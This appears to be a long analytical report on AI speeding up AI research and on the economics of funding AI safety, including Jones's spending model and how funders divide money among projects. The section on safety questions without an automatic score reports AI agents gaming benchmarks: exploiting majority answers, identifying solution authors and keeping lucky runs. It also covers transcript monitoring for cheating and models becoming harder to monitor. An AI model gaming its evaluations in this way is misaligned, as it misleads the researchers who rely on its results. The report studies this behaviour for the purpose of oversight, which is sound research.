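The range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these fields, is 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate is very rough, because it divides a typical yearly efficiency gain of 28 percent by 7 percent yearly growth in computing jobs and degrees. Forethought adjusted the estimates upwards because they leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and its best guess is 1 to 4.

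The main objection is that all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. More chips allowed more and larger experiments, so the extra researchers may deserve less of the credit. Researchers could also look for easy improvements at each new scale of computing, which they couldn't do if the number of chips stopped growing.

Forethought replies that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little computing power. These replies make a complete halt unlikely, but every workaround has drawbacks, and Forethought lowered its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a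 range that includes slowing, steady and accelerating progress.

Training time could be another limit, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) studied the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They looked at the loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research, and measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the effect has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared and has been rising. The estimate is a rough one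 based on reported gains among engineers, so it can't rule out that the loop will soon be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the loop. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

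Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

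According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the change to AI assistance. If so, other causes alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That counts against a strict limit from experiments, at least so far. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the period, so the assessment doesn't show what would happen if only the number of agents grew.

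### The checking bottleneck

Scientists in other fields already find that their research is increasingly limited by testing ideas rather than having them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

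Suppose a laboratory thinks of 100 hypotheses a month and can test all of them. If AI raises this to 200 hypotheses and 120 tests, the laboratory gets 20 percent more results and a backlog that grows by 80 hypotheses a month. Generating 400 hypotheses would not help unless the laboratory could tell which were most worth testing.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, and Google, which sells AI, led the study. Its results may also overstate the problem for AI safety, because many of the scientists have to do physical experiments, while most safety experiments run on computers, where agents can carry them out. But safety research has a similar problem when people have to check the results.

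People still often check AI output in routine use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise.

Checking an AI system's research can soon cost more than the research. Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to develop a safety method, at $22 an hour, and a researcher needs 10 hours to check it, at $100 an hour. The total cost is $1,220. If the agent's work became free, that total would fall by only 18 percent, while halving the checking time would cut it by 41 percent. A funder in this position would gain more from better tests and tools for checking than from cheaper agents.

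### Safety questions without an automatic score

Both Anthropic experiments used problems that a computer could score. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make their tests difficult to exploit, but the agents still found shortcuts. In the mathematics test, they used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the coding test, they identified which model had written each solution and which models' solutions were usually right. They also repeated runs with different random starting values and kept the luckiest run. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

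Even without cheating, a search that reports the best of many scores will overstate its success. If 150 methods are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Testing the winner on new data removes this error, so the second experiment's results on tests that Claude had not seen are more convincing than its other results.

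Those tests were still benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and that accepted methods may have damaged abilities it did not measure. The agents also mostly refined known ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used the same published technique. Refinement is useful where a good technique exists, but it is weak evidence that agents can find a new approach to a problem nobody knows how to measure.

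Some of the most important safety questions have this form. For example, developers want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had a real chance to escape their control. They can't safely run that experiment many times and score the results. An agent could write a persuasive argument that the model is safe, but someone would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

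Wen and colleagues think people might be able to train agents to work on questions that have no automatic score if they knew how to train strong models reliably with weak supervision. The poor transfer to code and to production training suggests that researchers have not yet found a general way to do this. Until they do, Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations.

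Checking also includes monitoring the agents for cheating. In the second experiment, another copy of Claude reviewed about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this review caught most cases, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. AISI has found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so the same check could miss more in future.

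### Will safety or capability research gain more?

Safety research could gain more from AI agents than capability research does if it is held back more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of computing power. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose labour has a weight of 80 percent in safety research and 40 percent in capability research, with experiments making up the rest and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Ten times as much labour would then multiply the output of safety research by 3.6 and that of capability research by 1.6. But if agents can do only half of the labour in safety research, because the other half is human judgment, its output would also rise by a factor of only 1.6. Which field gains more therefore depends on how much of each kind of research agents can do.

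Capability research probably gains more than safety research from AI researchers. Developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at coding or mathematics, and METR found the acceleration on tasks like these. Capability research also has a feedback loop, since better software lets a company run more and better agents. Safety knowledge doesn't directly add researchers this way, but it could help by making agents trustworthy enough to do more of the work.

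Risk depends on how much safety research people can finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research and makes safety research 1.5 times as fast. A system that would have taken four years to build now takes two, and in those two years researchers complete only three years' worth of safety work at the old pace. To complete four years' worth, they would need to produce a third more each year. If the elasticity of research output with respect to money is 0.5, that would take 78 percent more funding.

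## How much should society spend in total?

Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. That is nearly $5 trillion a year, while the largest charitable funders of AI safety expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026. But the calculation appears to include only a tenth of the cost. With the full cost included and the other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero. It would be 15.8 percent again if the risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The best amount also depends on the shape of the returns curve, which Jones chose without data.

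### Consumption or mitigation

Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that makes extinction less likely. The person chooses the amount of mitigation, x, to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here y is income, and u(y − x) is the satisfaction from consuming what is left after spending x. δ(x) is the extinction risk, which falls as x rises. V is the satisfaction from the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The risk arrives only once, after ten years in the baseline, and Jones gives no weight to future generations.

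The person should keep adding to mitigation until the next dollar costs as much satisfaction now as it saves, on average, later. This is the model's first-order condition:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones also writes the condition with an elasticity. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, then

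s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

where the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With the values that Jones considers cautious (0.01, 1 percent and 180), the best share is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

For a more exact answer, Jones uses the saturating curve introduced earlier,

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the initial risk, φ its removable share, α the effectiveness of spending and N the number of people.

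| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share of the risk | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Risk aversion | 2 | fixed |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | fixed |

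US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years will have 30 left when the risk arrives, so Jones counts three-quarters of this value. Discounting reduces it further, to about 122 years of consumption. A risk aversion of 2 means that when a person's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much to them. With these inputs, the condition becomes

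e^(6.93s) = 4.2·(1 − s)²

The 6.93 represents ten years of spending at the baseline effectiveness, and the 4.2 is the product of 6.93, the removable risk of 0.5 percent, and 122. Both sides of the equation are about 3 when s is 0.158. Spending that much would lower the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
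| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Removable share of 20% | 5.9% |
| Removable share of 80% | 20.8% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Both more effective and less effective mitigation lower the best share, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of information security.

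Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

All of these runs rely on an assumption about how effective spending is. Jones had no data on how much risk a year's GDP would eliminate, so the simulations treat every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) confirms that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in terms of the hazard it removes. Jones's cautious estimate of 1.8 percent uses an elasticity of 0.01, while the assumed curve has an elasticity of 0.275 at the best level of spending, and this difference in elasticity accounts for most of the gap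 between 1.8 and 15.8 percent.

### The cost of ten years

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 times annual GDP. It lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 times annual GDP at Jones's value of life (the model treats GDP and consumption as equal). The plan costs almost four times what its benefit is worth. Jones estimates that people would pay only 0.6 times annual GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk.

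The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation credits the person with ten years of mitigation but weighs the benefit against the cost of a single year. If it included all ten years' cost, it would be

e^(6.93s) = 0.42·(1 − s)²

With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety. Every later dollar buys less, so the best amount to spend is zero. It would also be zero if people spent all the money in one year, because the 6.93 would then fall to 0.69. The mismatch is in Jones's March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated the calculation in slides in August.

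Large totals are still possible if the risk is higher. The table uses the corrected equation and keeps Jones's other inputs.

| Extinction risk without mitigation | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% |

Mitigation becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepted those figures for the next ten years could defend spending on the scale Jones recommends, but the survey's questions were not limited to that period.

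Concern for future generations has a similar effect. If one future generation also counts, the corrected equation gives about 5 percent of GDP even at a risk of 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appeal to the distant future. For AI, that conclusion holds only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline or mitigation is more effective.

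### Changing only the curve

Jones tried many values for the inputs but only one shape for the returns curve. The next table compares that shape with three others. The 15.8 percent is Jones's result, and the other results are new calculations that use his value of life, risk aversion and initial risk of 1 percent. On each of the three smooth curves, spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years eliminates half of the removable risk.

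| Curve | Removable risk that remains | Best share, one year's cost counted | Best share, all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Jones) | e^(−6.93s) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + 10s) | 11.8% | 0 |
| Stretched exponential | e^(−2.19√s) | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Threshold at D | all below D, none from D onwards | D, if D is at most 38% | D, if D is at most 5.7% |

The smooth curves agree at 10 percent of GDP but differ below it. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year eliminates 7 percent of the removable risk on the exponential curve, 9 percent on the hyperbolic curve and 20 percent on the stretched exponential. When early spending eliminates more of the risk, less remains for further spending to eliminate, so it makes sense to stop at a lower level of spending.

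If returns have a threshold, society should spend either exactly D or nothing. With these inputs, the limit of 5.7 percent also applies to every other curve, because no programme can be worth more than eliminating all the removable risk.

If the initial risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the results that count all ten years' cost would equal those in the third column. The best share would then be between 8.6 and 15.8 percent on every smooth curve, so the shape would change the total by less than a factor of two. At a risk of 1 percent, whether society should spend nothing or 0.3 percent of GDP (about $100 billion a year) depends on the shape. Jones's slides describe that amount as "straightforward to justify", but the agreement with the stretched exponential is a coincidence.

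The best amount to spend can be zero on Jones's curve because the curve's slope is finite at the origin. The first dollar lowers the risk by a finite amount, αNφδ₀ in Jones's units, and no later dollar lowers it by more, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later one is either. This happens when the risk is small, when little of it can be removed, or when mitigation is ineffective. The best share was zero for these reasons in a third of Jones's runs, and it would be zero in roughly five in six if the simulations counted the cost of all ten years.

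With the stretched exponential, some spending is always worthwhile, however small the removable risk, because the curve's slope becomes infinitely steep as spending approaches zero. The best total may still be tiny. Neither kind of slope is based on evidence about AI safety. Companies also do some safety work for commercial reasons, so public spending may start partway along the curve.

### What would the money buy?

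Jones's main comparison is with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2025) doubts that the two cases are alike. Covid had an obvious link to individual deaths, and the cost of fighting it was well defined. The risk from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what investing in reducing it would involve.

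Funders can partly answer this objection at today's level of spending, which pays for researchers, computing power and tests of particular models, but the answer gets weaker as the total rises. Jones's slides list "What are some effective mitigation strategies?" as an open question, and Jones names no programme that could use trillions of dollars a year. Lashkari suggests climate change as a more realistic comparison, although its probabilities and harms are easier to predict than AI's. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change.

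Lashkari also mentions catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. The model can include these if people are willing to compare them with death. For example, if a permanent dictatorship would destroy half the value of life, a 10 percent chance of it would count as much as a 5 percent risk of extinction. Including this risk would raise the optimal total spending only if the same spending also made a dictatorship less likely.

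### Mitigation and slower development

Jones asks how much to spend on mitigation if AI development goes ahead regardless. Lashkari questions whether anyone can separate the decision about mitigation from the decision about development, because most of the mitigation measures experts propose would also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further, writing in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically.

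If Gans is right, the main loss from mitigation is the delay in AI's benefits, which a research budget leaves out. How much people lose by waiting depends on how much they value becoming richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated the largest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting for economic growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, that risk is 45 percent if risk aversion is 1, but 0.28 percent if risk aversion is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. Jones's model sets risk aversion at 2, so in that model people would lose little from a delay that only postponed economic growth.

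Slowing AI down could also delay medical advances. Jones found in earlier work that even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI halved their risk of dying from other causes. For them, losing those health benefits would be a major drawback of slowing AI down to reduce extinction risk.

Research that doesn't slow development avoids this cost, so Jones's question still makes sense for a narrower budget that covers dedicated safety research and testing. But the removable share of the risk would then include only what this work can eliminate by itself, which could be well below 50 percent. If that share were 20 percent, even an initial risk of 5 percent would be too low to justify any spending under the exponential curve, once the cost of all ten years is included.

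### Choosing without knowing the inputs

Each of Jones's simulations calculates the best amount to spend if all the inputs are known. A government has to choose without knowing them, and the average across simulations may be the wrong choice. Suppose the risk is 3 percent, and mitigation is equally likely to work as well as in the baseline or not at all. The best amount is 2.6 percent of GDP if mitigation works and nothing if it doesn't, which averages to 1.3 percent. But a government that doesn't know whether it will work should spend nothing, because the first dollar buys only 63 cents' worth of safety on average.

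Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike unknown probabilities and prefer to plan for the worst case, which could raise or lower total spending. If only the initial risk is uncertain, say between 1 and 10 percent, a government that plans for the worst case assumes 10 percent and spends 15.8 percent of GDP. If it's also possible that mitigation does nothing, the worst-case risk is the same whatever the government spends, so it spends nothing.

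The probabilities are in doubt. Lashkari notes that the surveyed researchers may have been overconfident or influenced by how the questions were asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Jones's simulations account for uncertainty about the size of the risk, but the ranges they use are also based on judgment.

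Finally, Lashkari points out that people learn about the danger while they decide how much AI to use, whereas Jones's model fixes one share of GDP for the whole period. A model with a single decision can't give any value to information that arrives later. The ability to learn is a strong argument for some early spending. In the example with a 3 percent risk, a test that revealed whether mitigation works would be worth about $500 billion, even though general spending on mitigation isn't worthwhile before the test.

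### Whose lives count?

Jones treats the loss from extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to count it as a greater loss. People may accept a risk to themselves because others would survive and have children, but extinction would leave no survivors.

Actual spending suggests a much lower value per life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on defence against asteroids, which cut the risk of one destroying the country over ten years by about 12 in a million. With a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of what Jones uses. At that value, Jones's original equation would also give zero. But asteroid budgets are poor evidence of what people want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work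 on asteroid defence. Voters may also find very small probabilities hard to judge.

Chevalier's other explanation is that a country gets only part of the benefit of preventing extinction. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, the first spending on mitigation would cost about $26 million per American life saved, on average. If all eight billion people count, the cost falls to about $1.1 million per life. A government that considered only its own citizens could therefore reject spending that would be worthwhile for the world, or wait for another country to pay. Jones suggests funding mitigation with a tax on AI chips, but if one country imposed the tax, other countries could still benefit without paying.

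### The next $100 million

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said of the exact total that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." The model is little help in judging whether the next $100 million is worthwhile, because Jones set the effectiveness of mitigation by guessing what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. Spending that much over ten years would take more than 1,500 times what the largest charitable funders expect to give in 2026.

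The three smooth curves agree at that level of spending but differ at today's. If yearly spending is $1.8 billion and the initial risk is 1 percent, the next dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety on the exponential curve, 61 cents' worth on the hyperbolic curve and about $8.60 worth on the stretched exponential. If spending has no effect until it reaches a threshold far above the current level, the next dollar buys no safety.

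An elasticity at today's level of spending would be more useful. Current charitable spending would come to $18 billion over ten years, so one percent more is $180 million. At Jones's cautious elasticity of 0.01, that increase would reduce a 1 percent risk by an amount worth about $3.8 billion, or 21 times the cost. The exponential curve, which has a finite slope at the origin, gives an elasticity of only about 0.0002 at this level, so the benefit is $76 million, less than half the cost. Jones's assumptions therefore give values for the next grant that differ by a factor of 50.

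A donor may also need a stricter test than a government. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online discussion of Jones's paper, one commenter notes that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000. With an elasticity of 0.01, the extra $180 million would save a life for about $22,000, counting everyone in the world. This spending would look better than GiveWell's charities if the initial risk were 10 percent, or if the donor also valued future generations.

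Another commenter warns that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk. None of the curves above allows for spending that raises the risk. At current spending, $180 million would pay for itself if it lowered a 1 percent risk by about one part in 200,000, but nobody can measure a change that small or even tell whether the risk rose or fell.

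## How should a funder divide money among safety projects?

A funder needs less information to divide a fixed budget than to choose its size, because the best division depends only on the projects' relative returns. If every safety project turned out to be 50 times less effective than expected, the best total might fall to zero, but the best division of a given budget would stay the same.

The usual rule is to equalise marginal returns, as Coefficient Giving tries to do across its areas. Let V_A(x) and V_B(x) be the results of two projects at total spending x. If moving a dollar from one to the other can't improve the overall result, then

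V_A′(x_A) = V_B′(x_B)

where the prime marks a marginal return. A project whose marginal return is too low even before it receives any new money gets none.

Equalising marginal returns across projects gives the best division of money only if returns diminish. Suppose two identical projects each produce results equal to the square of their spending in millions of dollars. An even split of $100 million equalises their marginal returns but produces 50² + 50², or 5,000 units, the least of any division. Giving everything to one project produces 10,000 units.

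### One budget on every curve

Suppose research agendas A and B already have $20 million and $60 million, and B is worth twice as much as A at any given level of total spending. A funder has another $100 million to divide between them. The last column shows how much of the best possible gain the funder would lose by assuming logarithmic returns when returns actually follow the curve in that row.

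| Returns curve | New money for A | New money for B | Loss from assuming logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | $100 million | 20% |
| Square root | $16 million | $84 million | 3% |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | $29 million | $71 million | 1% |
| Logarithmic | $40 million | $60 million | none |
| Saturating | $45 million | $55 million | under 1% |
| S-shaped, midpoint $80 million | $62 million | $38 million | 9% |
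| S-shaped, midpoint $100 million | 0 | $100 million | 11% |
| Threshold at $100 million | 0 | $40 million | none, but $60 million wasted |

Under logarithmic returns, the marginal returns to A and B are 1/x_A and 2/x_B, which are equal when B's total is twice A's. The two agendas will have $180 million between them, so A should end up with $60 million and B with $120 million. Under a power law with exponent b, B's total should be 2^(1/(1 − b)) times A's. That is 2.7 times when b is 0.3 and 4 times when b is 0.5 (a square root).

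In the saturating row, each $50 million halves what remains of an agenda's problem, so B should end up with $50 million more than A. If $10 million were enough to halve it, B should end up only $10 million ahead, and A would get $65 million of the new money. The S-shaped rows use the logistic curve with a steepness of 0.1 per $1 million.

In the threshold row, neither agenda yields anything until its total funding reaches $100 million. B gets the $40 million more it needs. The other $60 million isn't enough for A, which needs $80 million more, so the funder should use it elsewhere.

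A funder who is confident that returns diminish smoothly doesn't need to know the exact curve. The logarithmic split loses at most 3 percent if the true curve lies anywhere between an exponent of 0.5 and a saturating curve. A mistake about the agendas' relative value loses more. If returns were logarithmic but B was really worth half as much as A, the best choice would be to give A everything, and the 40–60 split would achieve 19 percent less. Comparing the agendas carefully is therefore a better use of the funder's time than estimating the exponent.

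When returns depend on thresholds, a small error in the estimates can greatly change the best split. If each agenda needed $90 million in total, the $100 million would be exactly enough to complete both, with $70 million for A and $30 million for B. If each needed $91 million, the funder could complete only one and would choose B, leaving A with nothing. Under logarithmic returns, raising B's relative value from 2 to 2.1 would shift less than $2 million from A to B.

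### Dividing by existing spending

Funders rarely know the curves, so many use the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness instead. *Against neglectedness* quotes the version by 80,000 Hours, which calls the first two factors scale and solvability:

- Scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
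- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore correct for any returns curve, as long as solvability is measured at the current level of spending. In practice, people often judge solvability without considering how much others have already spent. They then divide a constant by existing spending, which assumes that returns are logarithmic.

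Cotton-Barratt unintentionally arrived at the same form by modelling a problem of unknown difficulty. In that model, the value of the next dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is total spending so far and k measures tractability. Cotton-Barratt takes the match as some evidence for the framework, but it is evidence only for problems that fit the model, which gives logarithmic returns.

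In the example, the framework favours A if both agendas seem equally tractable. A's next dollar is worth 1/20 and B's is worth 2/60, so A's is 1.5 times as good. But if returns grow with the square root of spending, B's next dollar is 15 percent better than A's. B is the better choice whenever the exponent is above about 0.37. The elasticities in studies of science funding lie on both sides of this value, so they don't determine which agenda should get the next dollar.

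### How much can tractability differ?

Kwa, the METR researcher who estimated the effect of coding agents, has argued that most problems differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100. Suppose doubling the resources for a typical problem would solve 10 percent of it on average. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are at least that tractable. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and few important problems that easy remain.

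If this is right, a funder who considers one of two equally funded causes 300 times as important as the other should rarely prefer the less important one because it is easier. The argument depends on the assumptions that returns are close to logarithmic, that the problem has a solution, and that somebody has a plan for attacking it. The last two assumptions may both be false for teleportation.

Covid vaccines are an exception to the first assumption. When the virus emerged, nobody had worked on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of supplying one to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Anyone who measured tractability by the smaller increase would have put it close to zero.

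A hundredfold difference in tractability is also very large when the choice is between safety agendas. Agendas that address the same risk may be similar in importance, and under logarithmic returns this difference would justify spending 100 times as much in total on the more tractable one. Kwa's argument is therefore more useful for comparing AI safety with other causes than for choosing projects within it.

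### Are neglected fields the best ones?

A field may have little money because other funders assessed it and decided it wasn't worth supporting. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the extreme case where all other funders are well informed and share a donor's goals. They would already have equalised marginal returns among the fields they support, so the donor couldn't use existing spending to judge where the next dollar would do most good among those fields, and fields with no money at all would be the worst choices.

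The existing division of money between A and B may indicate their relative value. If well-informed funders with the same goals gave B three times as much as A, and returns are logarithmic, they presumably think B is worth three times as much. A new funder who trusted their judgment completely would give A $25 million and B $75 million. One who moved only halfway toward their view, and so valued B at 2.5 times A, would give A $31 million and B $69 million.

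Neglect is a better guide when a funder knows why others have neglected a project and the reason isn't low value. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* suggests looking for results that matter more to the donor than to other funders. For example, AI companies would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they probably spend too little on research that mainly protects everyone else.

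Returns can also be low because a field is too small. *A cause can be too neglected* describes the difficulties of starting one: researchers have to build up knowledge from nothing, new organisations have only beginners to hire, and fundraisers have to interest people in a problem they have never heard of. Under the S-shaped curve with a midpoint of $80 million, for example, B's next dollar is worth 85 times as much as A's at current spending, although A is more neglected. Even so, the best way to divide $100 million is to give most of it to A.

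On this curve, a funder who always put the next dollar where it would gain the most would give B $87 million before switching to A. The remaining $13 million wouldn't be enough to reach the steep part of A's curve, so the total gain would be 13 percent below the best possible. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* proposes judging neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for a single dollar. By that standard, A is a poor choice for a donor with $1 million but a good one for a funder with $100 million.

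*Against neglectedness* raises a related objection for problems that pay off only once they are fully solved, and gives making advanced AI safe as a possible example. If solving such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every part of the work is equally necessary, and it doesn't matter how much others have already done. This holds only if someone eventually funds the rest. If nobody knows how much work the problem needs, expected returns may still be roughly logarithmic, which would make neglectedness relevant again.

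AI safety as a whole has hundreds of staff, so it has probably covered most of these start-up costs, but an agenda with three researchers may not have. Among neglected agendas, a small grant is best spent on one that has a capable team but is short of money. An agenda that nobody works on needs a funder who can pay for a whole team.

### Not knowing which agenda will work

Funders should split money between agendas because returns diminish within each one; uncertainty about which will work is not a sufficient reason on its own. Suppose a funder has $100 million for two new agendas and knows that only one can work, with a 60 percent chance that it is C and a 40 percent chance that it is D. If returns are linear, C should get everything, because each dollar there has the higher expected value. If returns grow with the square root of spending, C should get $69 million, and if they grow logarithmically,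 it should get $60 million.

The case for diversifying is stronger if either of two agendas could solve the problem by itself. Suppose $50 million gives an agenda a 30 percent chance of success and $100 million gives it 40 percent. Spending $100 million on one agenda gives a 40 percent chance of solving the problem, while splitting it equally between two gives 51 percent if their chances are independent. But if both depend on the same assumption about future AI systems, and succeed or fail together, splitting the money gives only a 30 percent chance. A funder who wants protection against being wrong should therefore choose agendas that would fail for different reasons.

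The calculation changes again if developers need both results. Suppose the value is the product of A's and B's outputs, and both follow a power law with the same exponent. B's higher value then increases the total value without changing how the funder should divide the money. The funder should bring each agenda's total funding to $90 million by giving $70 million to A and $30 million to B. A funder who treated the two values as additive would give too little to A.

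### Small donors, pooled funds and lotteries

A small donor can usually treat returns as linear. Under logarithmic returns, a $10,000 gift to an agenda that already has $20 million lowers the marginal return by only about 0.05 percent, so the donor can give everything to the best option.

The straight line fails if the recipient is small or needs a minimum amount. EA Funds, which pools donations for specialists to distribute, reports that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project goes ahead. Suppose five donors with $5,000 each choose independently and at random among five projects that each need $25,000. The chance that they all choose the same project is 1 in 625, but if they pool their money, they can fully fund one. They could also make pledges that take effect only if the project reaches its target.

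In August 2026, EA Funds launched a fund for early-stage AI projects with about $1 million. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to justify the rest. If one grant in 50 is a great success, a fund that makes ten grants has an 18 percent chance of at least one great success, and a fund that makes 100 has an 87 percent chance. The larger fund is more reliable, but its expected successes per dollar are the same. Pooling money in a larger fund raises expected returns only if that fund chooses grants better, does its work more cheaply or can meet minimum grant sizes that smaller funds can't.

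EA Funds argues that it sees more proposals than individual donors do and can compare them better. It has an obvious interest in this view, but Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* also favours pooled funds with specialist grantmakers for catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, has not yet evaluated the new fund. Two alternatives for small donors, EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, also closed in 2026.

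A donor lottery lets people keep the decision for themselves. Shulman (2016) explains in *Donor lotteries* that someone who puts in $1,000 could have a 1 percent chance of directing $100,000. Suppose research that takes $5,000 worth of time would make a gift 50 percent more effective. It isn't worth doing for a $1,000 gift, where it would add only $500 of value, but it would add $50,000 to a $100,000 gift. Only the winner does the research, so on average each participant spends $50 worth of time and achieves as much as a $1,500 gift would without research.

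Participants in a donor lottery don't subsidise each other's favourite charities on average. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a 90 percent chance of giving up $10,000 and a 10 percent chance of directing the others' $90,000, so the expected transfer is zero. A lottery could still do harm if some participants would support damaging projects and the larger sum made those projects more effective.

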